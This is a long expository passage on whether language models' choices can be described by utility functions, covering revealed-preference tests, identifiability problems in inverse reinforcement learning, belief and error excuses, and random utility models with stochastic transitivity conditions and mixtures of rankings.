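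This account could also turn out to be false. A model violates the condition if it takes the middle item from a list of three but the first item from a list of two. From kayak, horse and ten dollars, it takes the horse. If the researcher splits off the kayak, the model takes the horse from the remaining two, but then takes the kayak from kayak and horse. To run such tests, researchers have to record the order in which the options were listed instead of adding up the answers over both orders.

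### Utility over whole histories

A more general rescue assigns utility to histories. A history is a complete record of what a system observed and did. Let h* be the history that actually occurred, and define

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The system's course of action is the only one that maximises U, so U fits even on the strong thesis. We can extend the construction to what the system would have done in other circumstances. Let π(h) be the action the system takes after history h, and let each action a earn 1 point if a = π(h) and 0 otherwise. Over a fixed number of steps, the system earns every available point, and any departure from its actual behaviour loses at least one.

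This construction works only if the number of steps is fixed. Suppose the system normally ends a conversation after three steps and earns 3 points. If it departed from its normal behaviour at the third step, continued the conversation to ten steps, and otherwise acted as normal, it would earn 9. We can repair the construction by awarding no points after the first departure.

Since the recipe works for any behaviour, it fits the alphabetical program as well as a careful planner. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point against a common argument that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitable choices, will therefore act as if they maximise expected utility, and will therefore pursue goals. The last step doesn't follow if a system that merely twitches also maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes Shah's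 conclusion. She holds that the arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Her claim about how systems tend to develop may well be true, but it does not make it any easier to refute the hypothesis that a system maximises some utility function over histories.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning face a related problem when they try to recover an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal, and identifies degeneracy as a key issue. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. This is the constant utility function that always fits under the weak thesis.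 The strong thesis excludes it, but still allows the function over histories that makes the actual behaviour strictly best. More data of the same kind may not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward, although they offer a solution for problems with entropy regularisation, in which the agent also benefits from keeping its actions varied.

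Requiring an explanation to be shorter than the data rules out a utility function over histories that just lists everything the system did, but it can't tell us whether the utility belongs to outcomes or to histories. For 500 outcomes, a list of answers to all 124,750 pairs takes 124,750 bits, while a strict ranking takes only about 3,770. It would therefore be remarkable if a ranking reproduced the answers, and a single cycle would show that it doesn't. But if a ranking does generate the answers, we can define a function over histories as "1 for following this ranking and 0 for anything else", which is hardly longer than the ranking.

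Restricting the domain works better. Suppose utility depends only on what the chooser ends up with, and more money is better. Then someone who pays their way round a money pump has not maximised utility, because they could have kept both the original item and the money. A utility function over histories could still fit this chooser, who might enjoy swapping. The experiments described earlier already include such a restriction, since the researchers assign utilities to texts such as "You receive a kayak" and not to conversations in which the model picks the kayak. Anyone who switches to a utility function over histories after finding a cycle has replaced the hypothesis the experiment was meant to test.

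But excluding histories altogether would be a mistake. Some people would refuse to break a promise even for a better result, and a utility function over end states cannot describe them. Broome's rule is more sensible here, because a broken promise can justify a preference between two otherwise identical outcomes.

### Beliefs about the options

Beck discusses another of Thoma's examples, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. If we inferred that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful, we would probably make bad predictions about her next meal. The argument from belief generalises from such cases to the claim that a choice is evidence of a preference only in combination with what the chooser believes. On the standard view, as Thoma describes it, we explain why someone drinks from a mug by their preference for drinking coffee and the high probability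 they assign to the mug containing it.

A false belief can produce an apparent cycle. Suppose Sam picks avocado cream over hummus and hummus over wasabi, and then someone swaps the wasabi and avocado cream labels. Sam takes the dish labelled "avocado", and an observer who knows its contents records a choice of wasabi over avocado cream. The cycle disappears once we describe the options as Sam understood them.

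Removing an option can also change what a chooser expects. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which player 1 chooses a column and player 2 chooses a row. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| Player 2's choice | Player 1 chooses a | Player 1 chooses b | Player 1 chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a′ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| b′ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 10 |
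| c′ | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

For player 1, column c is never better than column b and sometimes worse, so player 2 expects player 1 not to choose it. Player 2's best row is then c′, and player 1 therefore chooses a and gets 2. If column b is removed, player 2 no longer has a reason to rule out c and chooses b′ in the hope of getting 10. Player 1 expects this and chooses c, which gives 1 when a would give nothing. Player 1 has then chosen a from a menu of a, b and c, but c from a menu of a and c, which violates the weak axiom even though player 1 wanted the highest payoff both times. A language model that negotiates with another system could show the same reversal.

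But if we can attribute any belief we like, no choice counts against any preference. We could claim that someone who has eaten wasabi all their life dislikes it, by supposing that they always mistake it for avocado. To rule out such explanations, we need evidence about beliefs that doesn't come from the choices those beliefs are meant to explain.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, collected such evidence from language models. They presented cases involving four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They asked each model for the probability that the patient had the condition and, separately, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

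The same diagnosis can reveal very different preferences, depending on the probability of illness. Let p be that probability, F the disutility of a false alarm and M the disutility of a missed illness. The expected disutility is (1 − p)F for diagnosing illness and pM for ruling it out. A model that minimises expected disutility therefore chooses the diagnosis only if M/F is at least (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.3, the diagnosis shows that the model treats a missed illness as at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If p is 0.6, it shows only that the model treats a missed illness as at least two thirds as bad.

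Yamin and colleagues took the stated probabilities as the models' beliefs and searched for the penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals that best explained the decisions. They then checked how often each model chose the option with the lowest expected penalty, given its stated probability and the fitted penalties. The share ranged from 61.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 82.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. If the stated probabilities were the models' real beliefs, between 18% and 39% of each model's decisions contradicted the hypothesis that it always minimises the expected penalty. When the fitted penalties were replaced with those the models themselves reported for the task in general, the share fell to between 24.2% and 58.0%.

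Even the higher figures call for some caution, because in some settings models deferred almost every time. A deferral cost of zero fits this behaviour whatever the model believes, since deferring then never has a higher expected cost than a diagnosis that might be wrong. A good match in such a setting is therefore little evidence that the model weighs probabilities against costs.

The researchers also tested whether errors in the stated probabilities could have distorted the fitted costs. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the median cost ratios in the main condition by at most 2.5%. Careless reporting therefore seems unlikely to distort the fitted costs much, but the result is less reassuring if a model consistently reports probabilities lower than the ones it acts on.

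If beliefs and preferences are separate, one should be able to correct a model's beliefs without changing its costs. Yamin and colleagues added the true probabilities to the prompts, and the share of decisions that matched the newly fitted costs rose to between 89.8% and 99.2%. But the costs had also changed, and the models now behaved as if deferring had a higher cost. When the researchers predicted the benefit of better probabilities while holding the original costs fixed, the predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual benefits. Using the new costs raised the correlation to 0.75, but the researchers had estimated those costs from the same decisions whose benefits they were predicting. When the prompts instead gave instructions about costs, predictions that replaced only the original costs with the requested ones correlated at 0.56 with the actual benefits.

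These results support eliciting beliefs before fitting preferences, but they make it harder to rescue a refuted fit by appealing to the model's beliefs. A researcher can't assume that a model would have chosen consistently if it had known the facts, because giving it the facts may change the preferences its choices appear to reveal.

### Errors and the planner that explains everything

Suppose we agree on the options and on what the model believes, and the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A defender of the utility function can still call one of these picks a mistake, but it could be any of the three. If C over A was the mistake, the ranking is A, B, C. If A over B was the mistake, it is B, C, A, and if B over C was, it is C, A, B. So the model could still have a utility function, but we can't tell which outcome it ranks highest.

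Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such excuses can rescue any reward function. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. So even if we knew what an agent would do in every situation, we could not exclude a single reward function without some assumption about the planner.

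It is natural to respond that we should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. They then consider three strange explanations of an arbitrary behaviour π:

- The agent has no reward to pursue, and its planner produces π regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
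- The agent gets −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three explanations fit, and all are close to the simplest possible. A program that specifies the simplest planner and reward producing π needs only one short instruction to run the planner on the reward and obtain π, and another to build any of the three strange explanations from π. The resulting program is only slightly longer than the original. The reward of 1 for whatever the agent does is again the function over histories, so simplicity does not exclude it even when we also count the planner's complexity.

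We also can't use simplicity to determine whether an agent wants something or its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Then −p with the reward −R produces the same behaviour as p with R, and the two explanations are about equally simple. Rubinstein and Salant imagine such a person, whose choices consistently minimise their own happiness because of a mistake in their "operating system". A utility function fits this person's choices perfectly but ranks everything in the opposite order to what they want.

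The proofs assume a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the strange ones. They support this by pointing out how much detail a realistic account of human bias would need, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem with opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them.

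An appeal to error can still be reasonable if it is specific. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model misreads outcomes that contain the word "not". Then the cycle should disappear when the researcher rewords those outcomes without the negation. If it does, we have a good reason to discard the original answers, but if the cycle remains, the suspected misreading doesn't explain it.

### Changed preferences and the dispute over maximisation

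A chooser whose preferences change can also produce a cycle, even if each choice matches the preferences held at the time. This is plausible for a shopper over several weeks, but less plausible for a language model that answers each question in a new conversation, because its parameters stay fixed and it has no memory of earlier questions. Within a single conversation, earlier answers remain in the prompt and could influence later ones.

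Repeating the questions in a random order makes it harder to explain a cycle of choices by saying that the model's preferences changed. If the model keeps picking A over B, B over C and C over A, its preferences would have to change each time to match the question. That explanation is hardly different from treating A as a new option on every menu.

Economists have argued about how much such excuses matter for the claim that every decision-maker maximises something. As Dasgupta and colleagues report, Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that no evidence could falsify this claim. Because it doesn't specify what each person maximises, refuting it would apparently require finding someone and checking that they maximise none of infinitely many things.

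Dasgupta and colleagues reply with another claim of the same form, that every person brought up in a non-clinical environment was exposed in their first year to some air pollutant that turns people completely bald by the age of 25. We can refute this without examining every pollutant, by finding one 30-year-old with hair. Similarly, on the strong thesis, a cycle rules out every utility function at once. Philippe Mongin also used utility theory as his example in a 1986 article on whether evidence can falsify statements of this form.

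Bruce Caldwell accepted Boland's conclusion in 1983 but gave other reasons. He objected that the claim that people maximise doesn't specify what they maximise, which might as well be "glitch". Dasgupta and colleagues answer that this makes no difference. They are right, because someone who ranks all options by their glitch will not choose in a cycle, whatever glitch is. Caldwell also argued that a violation of the revealed preference axioms might reflect a change in preferences or information. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that we can define a maximiser as someone whose choices all fit a single ranking, so that a change of preference counts as a violation.

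This reply makes the claim testable by strengthening it to say that people maximise the same utility function over time. Someone who maximises one utility function in their youth and another in middle age would refute this stronger claim, but not the weaker claim that people always maximise some utility function at the time they choose. Caldwell is right about the weaker claim, since it permits a new utility function for each choice. But researchers who fit one set of utilities to thousands of a model's answers are committed to the stronger one.

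Dasgupta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that observation alone can't refute even the stronger claim, because the observer might have described the options wrongly. This is true, but the problem isn't unique to utility theory, since by their own account no empirical refutation is logically conclusive. It is more useful to ask how wide a range of choices each excuse would allow.

### The price of each rescue

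Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between each pair of three outcomes, presenting each pair once in each order. The model gives six answers, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. On the strong thesis, they divide as follows.

| Hypothesis | Patterns it permits |
|---|---|
| The model always picks the first-listed answer | 1 |
| The model follows one strict ranking of the outcomes | 6 |
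| Each outcome is a new option when its rival changes | 8 |
| The model follows one strict ranking with at most one error | 30 |
| The model follows one strict ranking with at most two errors | 56 |
| Preferences may change before any answer, or utility belongs to whole histories | 64 |

A ranking permits only six patterns of answers, because the model has to choose the same outcome in both orders and avoid the two possible cycles. If an outcome counts as a new option whenever its rival changes, those two cycles are also permitted, so they no longer refute the fit. The model must still choose the same outcome when only the order changes. Allowing one error can't rescue the ranking from a cycle that appears in both orders, because the researcher would have to reverse both answers for one pair. Allowing two errors can, but it also excuses almost every other pattern.

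This experiment cannot test a hypothesis that permits all 64 patterns. A hypothesis that permits fewer can still be a bad excuse if the researcher chose it only after seeing the answers. The coffee drinker's meeting is a good explanation because we can check her diary and can expect her to drink tea before her next meeting. Sam can tell us what she thought was on the spoon. Likewise, a researcher who decides after finding a cycle that the kayak was two different options should say what distinguishes them, then ask the model new questions in which only that feature changes.

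## Choices that vary from one trial to the next

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between the kayak and the horse in twenty separate conversations, and the model picks the kayak nineteen times and the horse once. If every answer counts as a choice, the one horse answer refutes every utility function on the strong thesis. The weak thesis requires only that the two utilities be equal, so the model counts as indifferent, just as it would if the answers had split ten and ten.

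A random utility model uses the difference between nineteen wins and ten, which neither thesis does. It lets each option's utility vary from one occasion to the next, and the chooser always takes the option with the higher utility at that moment. How often an option wins therefore shows how far its utility tends to lie above its rival's. Many real sets of preferences violate transitivity in places, and Mazeika and colleagues use such a model so that they can treat those violations as noise. The drawback is that an observation can then refute the fit only in combination with an assumption about the noise.

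### Where the variation comes from

A language model's answers vary because software draws them at random. The model gives every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) a score called a logit, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If the letters A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the odds of A against B are e^((s(A) − s(B))/τ) to 1, where τ is a setting called the temperature. Researchers can choose the temperature, so they partly control how much the answers vary. With a score gap of 1, the software picks the higher-scoring letter 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 99% at 0.2 and 62% at 2.

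Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this procedure is exactly a random utility model. Drawing a token this way gives the same probabilities as adding an independent random number to each score and taking the token with the highest total. The random numbers are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, and multiplied by the temperature.

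The options here are tokens in one particular prompt, so this result doesn't prove that every language model has a utility function. A kayak listed under A may get a different score from a kayak listed under B. In Buchanan and Foster's experiments with financial portfolios, moving an option to another place in the menu could change its score, and adding a clearly worse third asset could change the strength of the preference between the first two. Their result holds for any scores, however erratically they change between prompts, so it can't show that a single set of utilities lies behind them.

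### The Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry formulas

In the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit, each outcome's utility comes from its own normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, independently of the others. The difference between two such utilities is also normal, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB². A wins whenever this difference is positive, so

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²)),

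where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the kayak has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the horse has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the square root is 1 and the kayak wins with probability Φ(1), or 84%. With standard deviations of 3 and 4 instead, the square root is 5 and the kayak wins only 58% of the time, although the means haven't changed.

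The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome a single score θ and sets

P(A over B) = e^θA/(e^θA + e^θB) = 1/(1 + e^−(θA − θB)).

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the system chooses A 73% of the time. The same formula applies to drawing one of two letters at a temperature of 1, except that the scores now belong to outcomes and must stay the same in every comparison.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that the kayak beats the ten dollars equal the odds that the kayak beats the horse times the odds that the horse beats the ten dollars. In the invented tallies, the kayak beat the horse 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), and the horse beat the ten dollars 70% of the time (7 to 3). The kayak should therefore beat the ten dollars at odds of 28 to 3, or about 90% of the time. The normal model with equal spreads gave 91%, so the choice of formula hardly matters here.

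He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, credit R. Duncan Luce with an exact test of the Bradley–Terry model. Provided no win rate is 0 or 1, the model fits if and only if, for every three options,

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(A over C) × P(C over B) × P(B over A).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, three independent answers are as likely to form a cycle in one direction as in the other. If the kayak beat the ten dollars 95% of the time instead of 90%, the two products would be 0.028 and 0.057. With enough trials to establish the rates, a researcher could then reject the model even though the majority choices follow a consistent ranking.

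### Constant utility can now fail

On the weak thesis, a constant utility function permits every choice, so no record of choices can refute it. In both formulas above, however, constant utility makes the means or scores equal, so each option in a pair has a probability of exactly one half, whatever the standard deviations. A fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 20 tosses only about 0.6% of the time, so choosing the kayak 16 times out of 20 is fairly strong evidence against constant utility.

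This refutation assumes that the noise is unbiased. An indifferent model might break every tie alphabetically and so pick the horse over the kayak in all twenty trials. The data would then rule out equal utilities combined with unbiased noise, but not equal utilities alone. Researchers who use these models of noisy choice are replacing the assumption that choosers always want money with an assumption about how choosers break ties.

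### The same noise for every option

Suppose the utility of an option A on each trial is a fixed number u(A) plus noise, and the noise is independent and identically distributed, meaning that it is drawn independently from the same distribution for every option and trial. Suppose also that this distribution is continuous. The system then chooses A over B with probability F(u(A) − u(B)), where F(x) is the probability that B's noise exceeds A's by less than x. F is the same for every pair, never falls as the gap in utility grows, and equals one half when the gap is zero. It is below one half for every negative gap, because two draws from the same distribution can always land very close together.

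If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, neither utility gap is negative. The gap between A and C is the sum of these two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. A must therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Rates of 80% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 75% for A over C violate it, because 75% is less than 80%.

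Four options allow a further test. If A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then normally u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D). Rearranging gives u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D), so A should beat C at least as often as B beats D. Suppose the rates are as follows.

| Pair | Wins for the first-named option |
|---|---|
| A against B | 70% |
| B against C | 60% |
| C against D | 60% |
| A against C | 75% |
| B against D | 80% |
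| A against D | 90% |

Every set of three options satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but A beats C less often than B beats D. So satisfying the condition on every triple doesn't establish that fixed utilities with identical noise produced the answers. According to He and Natenzon, strong stochastic transitivity corresponds to a looser model called simple scalability, in which an option's win rate rises with its own utility and falls with the other option's, but need not depend on the difference between them.

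People violate the strong condition even when there is a right answer. He and Natenzon describe a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo, who asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates identified it 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but only 67% when the shape was different. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles, so the strong condition required at least 85% in the second comparison too. Area itself is transitive, but rectangles are harder to compare when their shapes differ.

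The same thing happens with preferences. In an example that He and Natenzon trace to L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony. If the child always picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, and picks the plain bicycle over the pony half the time, the strong condition implies that the child should always pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony. It seems more sensible to reject the condition than to conclude that the child has no preferences. A list of outcomes for a language model to compare could easily contain similar triples, such as a kayak, a kayak with a spare paddle and a horse.

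Random utility models satisfy the strong condition if their noise is identically distributed. Chawla and colleagues, who use this condition to test language models, state that all random utility models satisfy it, including Thurstone's. But Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate variance for each outcome, so a violation of the strong condition doesn't refute the model they fitted.

### Outcomes with their own amount of noise

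Suppose A, B and C have normally distributed utilities with means 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations 10, 0.1 and 0.1. A beats B with probability Φ(1/√100.01), or 54%. B beats C with probability Φ(1/√0.02), or almost 100%. A beats C with probability Φ(2/√100.01), or 58%. The strong condition requires A to beat C almost every time, so it fails badly, even though the majority choices follow the order of the means. A's utility varies so much that A doesn't reliably beat B or C. A model's utility for an outcome might vary this much if the outcome's description were too vague to evaluate.

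Independent normal utilities still impose a condition on the sizes of the win rates. Let d(A,B) = √(σA² + σB²). Since d(A,B) is at least σA and d(B,C) is at least σC, their sum is at least σA + σC, which is at least d(A,C). So d behaves like a distance, and going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then μA ≥ μB ≥ μC, and

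(μA − μC)/d(A,C) ≥ ((μA − μB) + (μB − μC))/(d(A,B) + d(B,C)).

The right-hand side lies between (μA − μB)/d(A,B) and (μB − μC)/d(B,C), just as a driver's average speed over two stretches of road lies between the speeds on each. The rate at which A beats C must therefore be at least as high as the smaller of the other two rates, a condition called moderate stochastic transitivity. The example above meets this condition because 58% is more than 54%. The condition would fail if A beat B and B beat C 95% of the time each, but A beat C only 51% of the time.

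He and Natenzon prove that a slightly stricter version of this condition, which finite data can't distinguish from it, holds exactly when the win rate depends on the difference in utility divided by a distance between the options. The distance might reflect how hard the options are to compare, as with the rectangles. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) similarly interprets it as capturing how features other than utility affect choice. He and Natenzon also discuss an experiment in which female túngara frogs chose male call B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%. These rates satisfy the moderate condition but violate the strong one.

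The moderate condition implies that majority choices are transitive, since the smaller of the two rates is at least one half. This property is usually called weak stochastic transitivity. A clear majority cycle therefore refutes every model with independent normal utilities, whatever their variances. Rates of 95%, 95% and 51% also refute every such model, even though the majority choices follow a ranking.

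### Mixtures of rankings

A more permissive model drops the fixed utilities and the normal distributions. On each occasion the chooser follows a strict ranking of the options, which can vary between occasions according to any probability distribution. The probability of choosing A over B is then the total probability of the rankings that place A above B.

Consider the three statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". A ranking can make at most two of them true, because all three together would form a cycle. If every ranking makes at most two of them true, the average number of true statements is also at most two. Since that average is the sum of the three probabilities,

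P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is called the triangle inequality. The same argument applies to the cycle in the opposite direction.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates the inequality with a student called Jim, who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places each time. Two thirds of the time, she picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. Jim questions her rationality because these majority choices form a cycle. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses the nearer meeting place, so her ranking is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Two of the three rankings place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. The three proportions therefore sum to exactly 2, and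 a mixture of the three rankings fits her choices.

If each rate were 90%, the sum would be 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could produce. Suppose the chooser sometimes enters a state in which it would choose in a cycle, making all three statements true, and follows some ranking the rest of the time. If the cyclic state has probability c, the sum is at most 3c + 2(1 − c), or 2 + c. To reach 2.7, c must be at least 0.7, so the chooser would have no ranking at least 70% of the time.

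A mixture can also fail when the majority choices are transitive. Jim considers switching to another adviser, who chooses A over B in 90% of cases, B over C in 90%, and A over C in 70%. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. To fit a mixture, this adviser would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. So neither transitive majorities nor a mixture of rankings implies the other. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) also notes that random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise never produce majority cycles. Without that restriction they can, as the first adviser shows.

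Regenwetter and colleagues report that when choices are forced and there are at most five options, a mixture exists whenever all the triangle inequalities hold. With six options, the inequalities are no longer sufficient. In an example from He and Natenzon, restated here with letters, a chooser always takes A over C and F, B over C and E, and D over E and F. At most one of the statements "C is above D", "E is above A" and "F is above B" can then be true in any ranking. If C is above D, then A is above C, C above D and D above E, so E can't be above A. The same reasoning with B and F rules out F above B. If F is above B, then A is above F, F above B and B above E, so E can't be above A. The probabilities of the three statements therefore can't add up to more than 1 in a mixture. But the chooser could take C over D 54% of the time, E over A 38% and F over B 38%, which adds up to 1.3. With suitable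 rates for the remaining pairs, every set of three options still satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity and therefore the triangle inequalities. Checking only triples could therefore miss a failure among 500 outcomes.

### Noise that depends on the pair

We could instead keep fixed utilities but let the amount of noise differ for every pair:

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B))/s(A,B)),

where s(A,B) can be any positive number. Some researchers might expect this to fit anything, since there are now as many noise scales as win rates. But A still wins more than half the time exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B), so a majority cycle refutes the model. Transitive majorities are the only requirement, as He and Natenzon prove. For example, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit rates of 95%, 95% and 51% if s is about 0.61 for each neighbouring pair and about 80 for A and C.

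To fit everything, the noise must also be able to favour one side:

P(A over B) = Φ(u(A) − u(B) + b(A,B)).

We can now set every utility to 0 and choose each bias b to match the observed rate. A bias of 1.28 at each step reproduces the 90% cycle, and the same method works for any rates strictly between 0 and 1. This is the constant utility function again, with the biases alone accounting for the rates. As when we treat an option as new on every menu, we can't use the biases for the pairs already tested to predict anything about the next pair. A bias towards whichever outcome is labelled A is different, because one number has to fit every pair and may fail to.

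### How much each model excludes

Three outcomes give three win rates, one for each pair, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a cube. Roughly speaking, the smaller the share of the cube that a condition permits, the more easily data could refute it.

| Assumption | Condition on three outcomes | Share permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | Odds multiply | 0 |
| Same independent noise for every outcome | Strong stochastic transitivity | 1/4 |
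| Independent normal utilities with their own variances | Moderate stochastic transitivity | 1/2 |
| Any mixture of rankings | Triangle inequality in both directions | 2/3 |
| Unbiased noise with a scale for each pair | Weak stochastic transitivity | 3/4 |
| Noise with a bias for each pair | None | 1 |

The majority choices in the three pairs can combine in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so weak stochastic transitivity permits three quarters of the cube. The strong condition also requires the rate between the top and bottom outcomes to be the largest of the three, which is true in a third of that region, or a quarter of the cube. The moderate condition requires only that this rate is not the smallest, which is true in two thirds of the region, or half the cube. The triangle inequalities cut off two opposite corners of the cube, each with a volume of one sixth, and permit the remaining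 two thirds. In the Bradley–Terry model, two rates determine the third, so the permitted points form a surface with no volume.

For three outcomes, then, an arbitrary mixture of rankings is slightly easier to refute than transitive majorities, even though the mixture allows majority cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues note that the mixture model permits a smaller volume of win rates than weak stochastic transitivity does.

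A condition with a higher threshold can be easier to satisfy. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) proposes a condition for language models under which, if A beats B and B beats C at least 90% of the time, A must also beat C at least 90% of the time. It also defines a 75% version and describes both as progressively more demanding than weak stochastic transitivity. But a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, satisfies both conditions because no rate reaches either threshold. The 90% condition excludes only 5% of the cube and the 75% condition about 22%, compared with 25% for weak stochastic transitivity. The two conditions are useful for testing whether confident choices are consistent with each other, but satisfying them doesn't guarantee that the options can be ranked.

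Temperature affects some of these tests but not others. If a researcher uses a single prompt for each pair, changing the temperature divides every score gap by the same number. This changes the sizes of the win rates but not their order or which of them exceed one half, so win rates that satisfy the weak, moderate or strong condition at one positive temperature satisfy it at all of them. The same is true of the Bradley–Terry model, because score gaps that add up still do so after division.

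The triangle inequality, however, depends on the sizes of the rates. Suppose a model's scores favour A over B, B over C and C over A by 1 each. At a temperature of 1, each rate is 73% and their sum is 2.19, which refutes every mixture of rankings. At a temperature of 1.5, the same scores give rates of 66% and a sum of 1.98, so a mixture fits. Song and colleagues calculated choice probabilities for 20 language models directly from such scores, using temperatures from 0.2 to 2, a range wide enough to change the result in this example. A researcher who reports that a mixture fits a model should therefore also report the temperature.

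### One agent, several characters or neither

Regenwetter and colleagues treat a mixture as one decision-maker in different mental states, with transitive preferences in each. Jim's adviser is a convincing example because we can identify her states from her timetable, without looking at her choices, and predict that she will pick the alumni centre every Monday. A single utility function that ranks places by their distance from her classroom explains all three rankings, so her preferences never really changed.

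Regenwetter and colleagues think that most reported cycles in human choice have a similar explanation. They reanalysed a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky, who had selected eight people because they seemed prone to cycles. Each person chose twenty times between each pair of five gambles, and only one person's choices departed significantly from a mixture of rankings. In Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment, 18 people chose between gambles in each of three sets, and only one departed significantly, in two of the sets. But these people had no timetable to consult, so the different mental states are inferred from the fit.

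Birnbaum (2011) disputes this approach in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, partly because it relies on separate win rates rather than patterns of answers. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A on half of all days, and reverses every choice on the other half. Each win rate is 50%, so a mixture of rankings fits perfectly, even though this person never follows a ranking. An observer could detect the cycles by comparing answers given on the same day.

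It's less clear what the different states would be in a language model. If the model answers with a single letter and the prompt stays the same, it computes the same scores on every trial, apart from small numerical differences on some systems. The random draw comes afterwards. The mixture therefore only summarises the model's probabilities, and doesn't mean that the model is in an "ABC" state on one trial and a "BCA" state on the next.

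Different states are more plausible if the prompt varies or the model writes out its reasoning before answering. If the wording varies, a researcher can analyse each wording separately to see whether it produces a stable ranking. If the model reasons first, an early random draw could lead to a different argument and therefore a different ranking. To test this, a researcher could save one piece of reasoning about all three outcomes, then ask about each pair in a separate copy of the conversation. If a mixture of states explains the answers, each piece of reasoning should produce a ranking, though the rankings may differ between pieces.

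Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several perspectives, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". Millions of people with incompatible values wrote the text used to train language models, and many more supplied the feedback used in later training. Chawla and colleagues therefore fit a mixture in which the model first draws one of several sets of scores and then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to it, with some chance of tossing a fair coin instead. The resulting win rates are still those of a mixture of rankings, so win rates of 90% around a cycle would refute it however many sets of scores they allowed.

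A component may reflect confusion about a fact rather than a character with its own values. Chawla and colleagues also asked models which of two American cities had more people. In the mixture they fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components placed Denver third out of 50, nearly level with New York, while the dominant component placed it 41st. This looks like confusion about Denver, which is how Chawla and colleagues interpret it. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from a single ordering with correlated noise, and that they have no independent evidence for the components. If a component were a character, one would expect it to reappear on other topics. For example, a character who protects children in one set of dilemmas should also do so in another.

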